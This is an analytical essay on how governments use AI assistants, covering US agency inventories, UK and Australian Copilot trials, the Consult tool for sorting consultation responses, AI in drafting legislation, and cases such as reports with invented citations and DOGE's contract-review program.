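The longest official record of adoption comes from the United States, where federal agencies must publish inventories of their uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares three years of these inventories. In 2023, 21 agencies reported 710 uses, and in 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total each year, while the 11 small agencies that took part in 2025 reported only 60 uses.

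These figures exaggerate how much assistants had spread. They cover every kind of AI, including older systems that sort documents or recognise images, and some offices listed ordinary statistical software. Clearer instructions from the White House budget office probably account for part of the growth. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not been deployed. The entries also don't indicate how many people use each tool.

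The inventories give one rough indication of how closely use is tied to decisions. Agencies must label a use "high-impact" if the output is the principal basis for certain consequential decisions or actions. They labeled 445 uses this way in 2025, about 12% of the total. The newly labeled uses included tools for health-care billing and diagnosis, which matter to patients but have little to do with national policy or international risk.

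The Department of Defense and some intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting, so the inventories may leave out some of the most consequential uses. Brookings mentions Wall Street Journal reports that the department used Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro. If those reports are right, no inventory would record that use.

By summer 2025, Redbox, an assistant built inside the British government, had more than 6,000 users who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about one per user each working day. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. Marsh adds that the Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice had arranged ChatGPT licences for 2,500 civil servants. Officials therefore had fairly broad access by 2026, but many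 had not had the same tool for long.

Rules in some Irish government departments limited how staff used AI even when they had access to it. In 2026 an opposition politician asked ministers how their departments used AI, and The Irish Times collected the replies. The Department of Public Expenditure gave all its staff Copilot Chat and let them use it for background research, but not to generate memoranda for Government, the papers on which the cabinet makes decisions. The Department of Finance had a similar rule. Health banned generative AI from official work unless there was an approved business case, and Climate did not use AI at all. Enterprise let staff use AI for first drafts and to support decisions.

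Such rules are reasonable, because a false claim in a cabinet paper could do real harm, but they also keep the assistant away from the documents through which it would most directly affect a decision. Attitudes may be changing. The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026) reports that a paper for a cabinet committee described AI as a reason to rethink how government operates, with the stated aims of better services and shorter waiting times.

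### What ministers did themselves

In June 2026, Tech.eu reported, citing a freedom-of-information reply, that the two British ministers most responsible for AI had not used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, both used AI in private. A government spokesperson said ministers concentrate on steering officials' work and making the final decisions, while officials use AI tools to support them.

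Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, consulted ChatGPT at work. New Scientist obtained a list of seven questions he had asked it, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious", so there is hardly any direct evidence of what senior people ask.

Official denials may also be narrower than they sound. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, especially Claude, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. Marsh finds it hard to see how structuring his thoughts could fall outside a minister's job. The British reply might rest on a similar distinction, although Kendall has told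 the BBC that she uses AI "personally rather than at work".

A minister who never uses an AI assistant can still be influenced by one through her officials' briefings. Investigators who want to trace how it changed a decision will then usually have to look for its contribution several drafts earlier, in files the public cannot see.

### The vintage problem

Evidence about AI in government usually concerns older models. Part of the delay occurs before officials receive a model. American agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year starts, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in those 18 months. Security approval adds to the delay, because agencies approve a system as it exists on a given date and major changes usually require a new assessment. Brookings warns that a pilot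 may be obsolete before an agency can extend it.

Officials could therefore easily be working with a model a year or more behind the best. The gap varies, because a commercial assistant may improve whenever its supplier updates it, while a system that a government builds around one model stays the same until somebody replaces the model. No government can buy the best models, because developers keep them in-house at first. METR's investigation of Anthropic, as described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), found several unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable one thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with another model. This self-reported figure deserves little trust, but Anthropic's staff clearly had tools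 that no ministry had.

Publication takes longer still. Bean and colleagues' medical trial, for example, tested GPT-4o among other models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and participants used it between August and October that year, when it was three to five months old, which is quick for research. The researchers posted a preliminary version in April 2025, and the journal published the final version in February 2026. By then GPT-4o was 21 months old, and Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 4.6. A study of a government department would also have to wait for the department to buy the tool.

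Sometimes a tool is withdrawn before it is evaluated. In 2025, the Department for Business and Trade described its plans for evaluating Redbox, and the government began winding Redbox down the same year.

A result from an older model is still informative if the model's ability was not what limited its users. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models did well when they received the full scenario, so little of the failure came from gaps in their medical knowledge. To do better, a newer model would have to get users to mention the symptoms they left out, and then persuade them to act on its answer.

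## What civil-service trials measured

Most published trials of assistants in government concern office work, such as summarising meetings, drafting documents, searching files and writing code. The largest, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), gave licences to 20,000 British officials in 12 organisations. Two of those organisations also studied their own staff more closely: the Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), and the Department for Work and Pensions, in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The Australian Treasury's smaller *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) examined more closely whether the work itself improved. The main British source on programmers is the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025).

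Four of the five trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a paid assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams and can search any file its user has permission to open. All five used tools from 2024 or early 2025, so none of the figures below cover later tools.

| Trial | Tool and dates | Participants | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cross-government | Microsoft 365 Copilot, September to December 2024 | 20,000 licences, 7,115 survey replies | None | 26 minutes saved a day, by users' own estimates |
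| Department for Business and Trade | Microsoft 365 Copilot, October to December 2024 | 1,000 licences, 300 diaries | None for the diaries, 5 people for observed tasks | Savings on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Microsoft 365 Copilot, October 2024 to March 2025 | 3,549 licences, 1,716 survey replies | 2,535 staff without licences | 19 minutes saved a day, averaged over eight kinds of task |
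| Australian Treasury | Microsoft 365 Copilot, May to August 2024 | 218 staff | None | Help with basic administration, no clear evidence of better work |
| UK coding assistants | GitHub Copilot and Gemini Code Assist, November 2024 to February 2025 | 1,273 licences activated, 424 survey replies | None | 56 minutes saved a day, by users' own estimates |

### Where the 26 minutes came from

Near the end of the cross-government trial, the Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. Users chose from ranges between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour". Analysts counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, or as 60 minutes for the top range, and averaged the results. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, and more than a third thought they saved over half an hour.

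Participants estimated how much time they saved, and nobody timed their work. Capping the top answer at 60 minutes makes the average more cautious, but it doesn't correct for people misjudging how fast they are working. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The survey's respondents, about 36% of licence holders, may also have been unusually keen on Copilot. Around a fifth of licence holders did not use it in any 30-day period, yet only 2% of respondents said they hadn't used it at all. Someone who gave up on the tool in October had little reason to fill in a survey about it in December. If everyone who didn't reply saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 licence holders would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, but the headline figure depends heavily on how much time non-respondents saved.

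### From minutes to "two weeks a year"

The Government Digital Service calculated that 26 minutes a day would come to 13 days over a full working year. Its coding report gives the assumptions for a similar sum: a 37-hour week and five weeks of annual leave. After public holidays, that leaves about 227 working days of 7.4 hours each. The calculation is then

26 minutes × 227 days = 5,902 minutes, or about 98 hours
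98 hours ÷ 7.4 hours = about 13 working days.

On its British news site, Microsoft described the thirteen working days as "almost 2 weeks per year", which is an understatement, since thirteen working days is more than two and a half working weeks. But the assumptions used to calculate the thirteen days are much more generous.

The sum assumes the same saving on every working day of the year, but users may have been thinking of a day on which they used Copilot. At the Department for Business and Trade, only about 30% of licence holders used it on a typical working day. The sum also assumes that three months of novelty, training and encouragement represent a normal year. Finally, it assumes that officials can save up scattered minutes and spend them as a fortnight on one project, which they cannot do. Users in the cross-government trial reported saving about 9 minutes on tasks such as scheduling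 meetings and 24 on drafting documents.

Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* compares the savings to giving 1,130 civil servants a full year back. Multiplying 13 days by all 20,000 licences and dividing by a 230-day year produces that number, so the figure includes the full saving for people who weren't using the tool. The same calculation for the 7,115 people who replied to the survey gives about 400.

Even an accurate total of the time saved would not be a cash saving, because the wage bill falls only if staff leave. Gavin Sneddon, an analyst at GlobalData, told Verdict that "Time saved is added value. It is not a saving". Extra capacity would still help governance without any redundancies if officials did something useful with it, but the Government Digital Service concluded that it could not identify how people in the trial had spent the time.

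### What diaries and direct observation added

The Department for Business and Trade asked its Copilot licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November 2024. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they had used the output, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. The analysts counted the time spent as a loss if the output went unused or the task was done only because Copilot was available.

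These corrections greatly reduced the estimated time savings. The average saving per task fell from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis and from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for brainstorming. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour, and scheduling showed a loss of 0.6 hours after the corrections. Drafting documents then had the largest saving, at 1.3 hours, down from 1.5. Multiplying the averages by the number of tasks gives a weekly saving per diarist of more than four and a half hours before the corrections and about two hours after them.

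Two hours a week is about 25 minutes a day, very close to the cross-government figure. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both figures come from volunteers estimating how long the work would have taken without AI. The corrections may also be too severe, since a task someone does only because AI makes it easy can still have some value.

The department therefore watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without it do short tasks while sharing their screens. An analyst scored each piece of work out of 5 without knowing which group had produced it.

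| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Copilot users finished their slides over 40% sooner, which would count as a success in a survey of time savings, but the slides were full of errors that someone would have had to find and correct later. Colleagues without Copilot got full marks for accuracy on their slides. Copilot users were slower and less accurate in Excel, although the diarists had reported savings on data analysis. Emails were better with Copilot but only 13 seconds faster to write, while the diarists believed it saved them about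 12 minutes per email.

Each average comes from only a few people, and the groups may have differed in skill, so the department treats these results only as a supplement to the diaries. A current model would probably do better on the slides. But the observations are the only part of the five evaluations that measured both speed and quality, and quality fell on two of the four tasks. The most favourable result, on summaries, also matters most for policy, because reading long reports is a large part of an adviser's job.

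Interviewers also spoke to six colleagues without licences, who had seen no sign that the pilot had made their teams more productive. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, but it noted that this was not a key aim and that it had collected little data on it. The finding therefore leaves open whether Copilot raised productivity.

About 30% of the licences went to randomly chosen staff, and those who returned diaries were as satisfied as the volunteers, so the volunteers' enthusiasm is less of a problem than one might expect. But the randomly chosen staff supplied only 18% of the diaries, and those with little interest had little reason to reply. The department could also have used the random draw to run a proper experiment, comparing everyone drawn with similar staff who were not. Instead, licence holders named the colleagues who served as non-users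 in the observed tasks.

### A larger comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions came closer to estimating how long staff would have spent on their work without Copilot. It surveyed staff with Copilot licences and a sample of staff without them, matched by grade and business area, and asked both groups how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks. It then used regression to estimate the difference between the groups while holding other recorded differences constant. It reported that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

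The published figure of 19 minutes depends heavily on the analysts' decision to adjust for interest in AI. When they adjusted only for grade, age, job and similar characteristics, the estimate was 10 to 12 minutes. The department suggests that people keen on AI may spend longer on such tasks anyway, for instance because they like refining their emails, and that this would hide part of the benefit. That could be true, but the survey asked people to recall their initial interest after they had been using Copilot for months, and the department accepts that the experience may have affected their answers. Adjusting for something the tool has changed can make an estimate too high or too low, so the lower figures deserve as much attention as the published one.

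The 19 minutes is also an average of eight separate estimates, which range from 9 minutes a day on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information. Someone who does all eight tasks would save about 155 minutes a day by these estimates, yet only 30% of users claimed to save even one hour. Part of the gap between the groups therefore probably reflects how people answered the questions, not how long they worked. The estimate for scheduling meetings also suggests this, since users reported saving 19 minutes on a task where diarists at the Department for Business and Trade lost time.

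The 19-minute figure is an average for each kind of task, while the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial is a total for the day, so the 19 is not a more careful estimate of the same thing.

The department also acknowledges that managers and colleagues often influenced who got a licence, that nobody took measurements before the trial began, and that every outcome was self-reported. Users rated the quality of their own work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than non-users did, but no outsider read the work. Frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, had no access to the tool, so the trial provides little evidence about services to the public.

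### Treasury officials and programmers

The Australian Treasury found no clear evidence that Copilot improved the quality of people's work. Over 14 weeks, it surveyed participants and their managers, ran focus groups and collected examples of use. The trial may have been too short to show an effect. Another possible reason is that Treasury documents go through several rounds of revision, so any effect of a better first draft is hard to find in the final version.

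Many participants hardly used the tool. The Treasury's own summary, *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury*, reports that 22% used it at least four or five times a week, while most used it two or three times a week or less. Some had expected far too much of it and gave up. Others found it worse than AI products they had used elsewhere. This was partly because the Treasury's security settings restricted it, so a licence alone did not give people the model's full capability.

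The Treasury's trial was part of a larger one across many Australian government agencies, which had its own evaluation and drew more positive responses. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity* reports that 69% of respondents to the final survey thought Copilot made them faster and 61% thought it improved their work. About 40% could move time to more valuable activities, but the agency's *Evaluation findings* adds that checking and correcting output used up some of the gain, and that up to 7% of participants said Copilot had added time to their work. Participants in the larger trial had also volunteered.

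Programming should be a favourable case, since language models are best at code and tests can catch many of their mistakes. British public-sector programmers estimated they saved 56 minutes a day, which the Government Digital Service converts to 28 working days a year. But automatic records show more modest use. About a third of the people assigned a licence never activated it. On an average day, 418 of the 1,100 GitHub Copilot users were active, and users accepted only 15.8% of the lines of code it suggested. In the survey, 39% said they had committed AI-suggested code (saved it into a project).

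The tool may have saved time despite low acceptance, because a rejected suggestion can still remind a programmer how to do something. Users said that 21 of the 56 minutes saved came from reviewing code or analysis, 10 from learning and 24 from creating code or analysis. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the fact that most users had not reported committing any of the tool's code. The service warns that people may have counted the same minutes under more than one task and may have been too optimistic. Later tools write whole programs instead of completing lines, so current savings are probably larger, but Demirer and colleagues' findings suggest that only a fraction of such gains becomes finished software.

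### What auditors could find

If assistants gave officials this much extra capacity, departments' records should show lower costs, shorter queues or more finished work. In May 2026 the UK's National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, published a guide to overseeing AI in public bodies. The guide warns these bodies not to assume that productivity gains will become savings for the whole organisation, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*. Two months later, in *Effective government workforce planning is key*, the National Audit Office said the government expected £45 billion a year from digital technology and AI together. It urged departments to plan changes to staffing, skills and jobs to obtain it.

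Members of Parliament had similar doubts about using AI against fraud, a harder problem than paperwork. Fraud and error cost British taxpayers between £55 billion and £81 billion a year, and the government hoped that data analytics could save up to £6 billion of this. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee doubted that all public bodies were equipped to achieve such savings, and was not convinced that the government was making the best use of AI to fight fraud. It blamed old computer systems, scattered data and weak digital leadership. The same obstacles would limit an AI assistant that needs access to the data, although most of the AI suited to detecting fraud is not a chat assistant.

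In many cases the government did not keep the records needed to check whether Copilot produced savings, and none of these bodies checked and found that it had not. In June 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained in *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* that the government's digital roadmap had no metrics for assessing progress. In the government's October response, ministers said their financial systems did not allow them to publish annual spending on digital transformation, according to the committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Without a total for this spending, the government will struggle to show a return on it.

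No one outside the trial has therefore confirmed the 26-minute figure. In *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service*, a senior official who had run AI programmes in several departments told Civil Service World, under a pseudonym, that there was a lack of good evidence that Copilot's benefits justified its cost.

### Can freed time improve governance?

These trials mainly tested access and use, two of the five links between a model and a better outcome. They also offer some evidence on capability, mostly from the few tasks that the Department for Business and Trade observed. No evaluator followed a decision to see whether the assistant had changed it or whether the new decision worked out better. The closest evidence is what officials said they did with any time they saved.

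That evidence supports a better case for freed time than the headline figures do. Officials often put off important work because it isn't urgent. An official who suspects that a flood map is out of date, for example, may never get a free afternoon to check it. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions described an important project with no deadline and said they would not have had time for it without Copilot. Among users who saved time, 89% used it for other work, and about 60% used some of it to improve their work or plan ahead. Many government failures consist of a late inspection or an unread warning, and avoiding them depends more on having enough time than on exceptional ability.

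Better summaries could also help directly. Officials who can read reports in a third of the time and make fewer mistakes about them, as the small observed sample did, could consult evidence they would otherwise have skipped. A user with a hearing disability at the Department for Business and Trade said Copilot's notes let them catch up on missed points and contribute to meetings, instead of sitting quietly for fear of having misunderstood. Having one more person speak may change what a meeting decides, even if the notes save no time.

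The Australian Treasury calculated that a mid-level official would cover the cost of a licence by moving only 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work. The British figure of 26 minutes a day is 130 minutes a week. Even if users overstated it tenfold, the actual saving would meet the Australian threshold, though salaries and licence prices differ between the countries.

The main difficulty is where staff saved time. At the Department for Business and Trade, legal and policy staff found Copilot less suitable than human resources and communications staff did, because legal and policy work depends on context and exact wording. In the cross-government trial, policy teams reported that Copilot handled nuance and conflicting sources poorly. The most senior officials saved time too, but they were less likely than middle-grade staff to agree that Copilot had benefited them. Important policy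 decisions wait for these senior officials and ministers, so if junior staff draft faster, their seniors may simply have more to read.

This objection is weaker for the routine work that makes up most of government. An inspector who spends less time on notes can visit another site without needing a minister's attention. The Australian Treasury recommended testing AI's impact in an experiment once the products had matured, and inspections would be a good place to start. A government could randomly give half its regional flood offices an assistant, and a year later count the overdue inspections and the faults found and repaired. The time saved would have done some good if fewer inspections were overdue and more faults were repaired, but not if the offices had only produced longer reports.

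## AI in the writing of policy and law

An assistant's answer can affect a decision more directly when officials use it to work on the policy itself than when they use it to save time on email. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, divide policymaking into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting the result, and think language models are currently most capable at drafting. Governments have used assistants for all four tasks and to check drafts that people wrote.

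One of the earlier uses of AI in policymaking was reading evidence. In October 2024 the British armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, said AI was helping to analyse more than 8,000 responses to the Strategic Defence Review, about 2.2 million words, according to Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome*. At 250 words a minute, one person could read them all in about 147 hours, or four working weeks. A small team could therefore have read them without AI, so the benefit depends on what the team did with the time AI saved. Pollard said the team could concentrate on harder work, such as panels that challenged the submissions.

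### How Consult sorts responses

The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read some of the responses to draw up a list of themes, then read all of them and record which themes each one contains. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, does much of this work with language models. The incubator's own staff, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe the process:

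1. Software looks for common themes across all the responses to a question and produces a long list.
2. It condenses the long list into a shorter one and picks example responses for each theme.
3. Officials who know the subject merge, split, rename or add themes, and approve the list.
4. A language model reads each response and assigns it one or more themes. It can also choose "Other", for a reason that is not on the list, or "No Reason Given".
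5. Officials check the assigned themes and correct them.
6. The tool counts how often each theme appears.

For example, suppose someone writes that only nurses should inject lip fillers, because a friend got an infection from a dirty needle. Consult might assign the themes "practitioner qualifications" and "hygiene".

The incubator evaluated the tool on a live Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which had drawn responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. Six reviewers divided the responses among themselves. Each saw the themes that Consult had assigned and changed any that seemed wrong. The evaluators then treated the reviewer's version as correct and gave Consult an F1 score for each response:

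F1 = (2 × themes both chose) ÷ (2 × themes both chose + themes only Consult chose + themes only the reviewer chose).

If Consult assigns themes A and B, and the reviewer adds C, the score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The average was 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes 62% of the time. Consult therefore seems to disagree with people about as often as they disagree with one another.

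The comparison probably overstates Consult's performance, because the Scottish reviewers saw its choice of themes before making their own. They spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, so they may have accepted plausible themes that they would not have chosen themselves. Having reviewers assign themes without seeing Consult's choices would have been a harder test.

Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more for policy than the exact counts. On most questions, the reviewers' corrections moved themes by an average of about one place or less. But on one question they reversed the top two themes. Consult had counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, while the reviewers counted A 250 times and B 329 times.

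A more serious weakness is that Consult rarely flagged responses that raised a point missing from its list. It used "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or ways of marking a negative response, but others marked new themes. In a consultation, a point can matter even if only one person raises it. A nurse who notices that a draft law omits a dangerous procedure may be more useful than 300 people who repeat a familiar complaint. Reviewers later said that Consult's original long list had contained most of the missing themes, so keeping more of that list might solve much of the problem.

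### The water review

Consult's best-known use was in a 2025 review of how England and Wales regulate their water companies. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government projects that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million.

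The experts' 22 hours came to 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses. At the Scottish reviewers' median pace, they could have checked about 3,400, so they must have relied on a sample. The government intended this, having announced in May 2025 that officials would stop reviewing every response to major consultations individually. They would still review the themes and how Consult had sorted responses into them.

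The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair because Consult had two chances to match. A third human group that agreed with each of the others 55% of the time, and with both on 35% of responses, would match at least one of them 55 + 55 − 35 = 75% of the time without being any better than they were. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and still favour Consult, which scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

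The responses were also easier to analyse than one might expect from their number. Of the 50,114 that the Independent Water Commission (2025) received, 48,345 came through four campaigns run by pressure groups, and only 1,605 through the official website. Regulators, water companies and environmental organisations often sent long submissions in their own format, and the commission's policy experts read those individually. People therefore handled much of the evidence that was most likely to contain something new. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but it means the two-hour figure is a poor guide to whether AI can digest difficult evidence.

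The government says Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. It doesn't say how much sooner the decision came, or suggest that ministers would otherwise have decided differently.

### Drafting, and the trouble with detecting it

British ministers have confirmed that officials use AI on draft laws. In April 2026, Pollard told Parliament that defence officials could use approved tools to help draft policy and legislation but remained responsible for the result (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). A month later, Nick Thomas-Symonds, a Cabinet Office minister, said that officials who draft legislation most commonly use AI to check and critique their drafts (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026).

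*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) cites unnamed officials who say that an act of parliament contains text from a language model. It also reports that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review, which sets their budgets for several years. This use is much closer to a major decision than a trial of AI meeting notes is, but showing whether the analysis changed any budgets would require comparing the allocations with and without it.

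Such comparisons will be difficult because departments often do not keep suitable records. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves staff to verify AI output (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*).

Journalists have tried to measure AI use in policy writing with software that detects AI-written text. In December 2026 the Telegraph ran 260 government policy documents from the previous four months through a detector called Pangram. According to Infox.ru's *Telegraph* (2026), AI had written or helped to write 7% of them. The detector attributed 85% of one Ministry of Defence document to AI, and more than 70% of some documents from the foreign and environment ministries.

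Pangram scores a document in segments, so a score of 85% means that about 85% of the text resembles a language model's writing. The company puts its false-positive rate at roughly 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 260 human-written documents would produce an average of 0.026 false alarms, so false alarms can hardly explain the 18 or so documents that the Telegraph found. But Pangram advises against screening very formulaic text, such as template-based writing. Government documents often follow templates, so the rate could be higher for them. Even a rate of 1 in 100 would produce only two or three false alarms, so most of the 18 probably did involve AI. The number of documents involving AI could also be higher than 18, because a detector can miss text that a person has rewritten.

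AI detection scores also don't show who did the thinking. A policy would score high if an official settled every detail and then asked an assistant to tidy the prose, but low if she took the whole argument from an assistant and rewrote it in her own words. The same limitation applies to the finding in *Calls for greater transparency* that members of the Swedish parliament produced nearly 10% of their motions with the help of AI in the 2025–2026 session.

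### What parliaments have built

Several legislatures are using or testing AI, but announcements often make plans sound like finished systems. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the projects in Italy, Brazil and New Zealand. A Financial Times report in April 2025 made the United Arab Emirates' plan widely known.

| Legislature or government | Task | Status |
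|---|---|---|
| Italian Senate | Groups similar amendments and flags possible filibusters | In use, by the Senate's own account |
| Italian Chamber of Deputies | Summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards | Project with the Chamber's backing |
| Brazilian Chamber of Deputies | Classifies legislative material; an internal chatbot for staff | Classifier in use, chatbot being introduced in early 2026 |
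| New Zealand's law-drafting office | Writes first drafts of notes explaining each clause | Proof of concept, tested in 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Helps write laws, tracks their effects and suggests changes | Plan announced in April 2025 |

The Emirati government expected its system to make lawmaking 70% faster. The working systems do much less, sorting and summarising text that people wrote. The Italian Senate's tool might still affect what becomes law. A few members can delay a bill by submitting thousands of nearly identical amendments, and if staff can group these quickly, there is more time to debate the rest. But opposition members sometimes have good reasons for delay, and a tool that weakens filibusters mainly helps the majority.

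### The Estonian gambling tax

Estonia provides the clearest candidate for a real improvement. A mistake in its gambling-tax legislation let online casinos avoid tax in 2026, costing the state about €2 million a month. Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public flagged the problem using a mistake finder they had "vibe-coded" by describing the program they wanted to an AI model, which wrote the code. Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

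Checking a bill suits AI unusually well. The model needs only the text, not secret files or a memory of past negotiations, and a lawyer can check any clause it flags without having to trust the model. The government had not meant to exempt the casinos, so the mistake also had no obvious defenders there. Ministers would have put up much more resistance to an AI analysis that found their whole gambling policy was wrong.

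The value of the discovery depends on when someone else would have noticed the mistake. Tax officials would presumably have noticed eventually that the casinos were paying so little. The tool saved about €6 million if it gave parliament three extra months and parliament corrected the law at once, but almost nothing if officials were about to find the mistake anyway. Stokel-Walker reports Michal's recommendation but neither a corrected law nor a decision by parliament to adopt the tool, so the case is much better evidence for the capability link than for the last two links. If the drafters had run the same check before parliament voted, they could have prevented the entire loss.

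One success also doesn't show how often a checker raises false alarms. Drafters will be glad to have a checker that finds one real mistake in five warnings, but they will soon stop reading the warnings if it finds one in 500. A parliament could measure this with little effort by running the tool on old bills whose mistakes came to light later, then counting how many of those mistakes it catches and how many harmless clauses it flags.

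Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee reviews the government's assessments of what new regulations will cost and achieve. The committee (2025) found that AI can check whether an assessment followed the Treasury's method, but not whether its assumptions are defensible in the circumstances. It is considering training a system on its past opinions, but says it is an open question whether this would make the analysis more rigorous or just reproduce the committee's house style more convincingly.

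### Invented sources

Language models can also introduce mistakes, and the most embarrassing have been references to publications that do not exist. In May 2025 the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies cited in the report did not appear to exist. An epidemiologist credited with one of them said she had not written it. Some of the report's web links contained a marker associated with OpenAI's software, which strongly suggests that somebody had used ChatGPT. The White House blamed formatting and issued a corrected version.

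A few months later the consultancy Deloitte had to correct a report it had written for the Australian government, which had paid about A$440,000 for it. The report concerned a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that it cited publications that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

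In both cases the publishers removed the false references and said that the substance of the report still stood. If so, the conclusions had never depended on those references. They may still have been right, but readers had lost the means to check them. Newer models that search for sources before citing them should invent fewer references. However, a subtle misreading of a real paper is harder to catch than an invented paper, which outsiders can expose in a few minutes. The misreading may go unnoticed until someone who knows the subject reads both the paper and the report.

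### Cutting contracts and rules

In 2025 a software engineer in the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used a language model to identify contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and found that the model was given only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model sometimes got a contract's value badly wrong, giving $34 million for contracts worth as little as $35,000. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should run his code and simply follow its recommendations, and the department said that staff reviewed the contracts before it cancelled any.

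A better model with the full contracts would have avoided the errors that ProPublica found. But it would not have settled which services veterans need, and the engineer's instructions left that question largely to the model. The program was following its users' instructions, so a more capable AI that followed them just as closely could have made more accurate cuts that were still unwise.

The same team planned to use AI to review about 200,000 federal regulations and remove half of them, the Washington Post reported in July 2025. The Department of Transportation has since planned to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for new rules. Removing obsolete rules faster would be a gain, but the number of rules removed does not measure how many were obsolete. American agencies must follow set procedures when they change a rule, and Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warned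 in Stokel-Walker's article that a judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if an agency skips them. A court case could take years, longer than the weeks saved on drafting.

### When everyone can write a 20-page objection

Members of the public also use AI assistants to write to the government. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports that complaints to British councils used to run to about two pages. Most are now around ten times as long, according to the head of an association of council lawyers. Chatbots often turn a complaint about bin collections or a planning application into a legal claim, sometimes citing invented cases or another country's law. A caseworker for one member of parliament said AI was involved in half of the emails her office receives.

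Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026) adds that researchers at the Hertie School in Berlin, the Cooperative AI Foundation and GovAI call this "agentic flooding". A resident can produce a long complaint in seconds, but an official may need hours to work out what the resident wants, and councils get no extra money when complaints rise.

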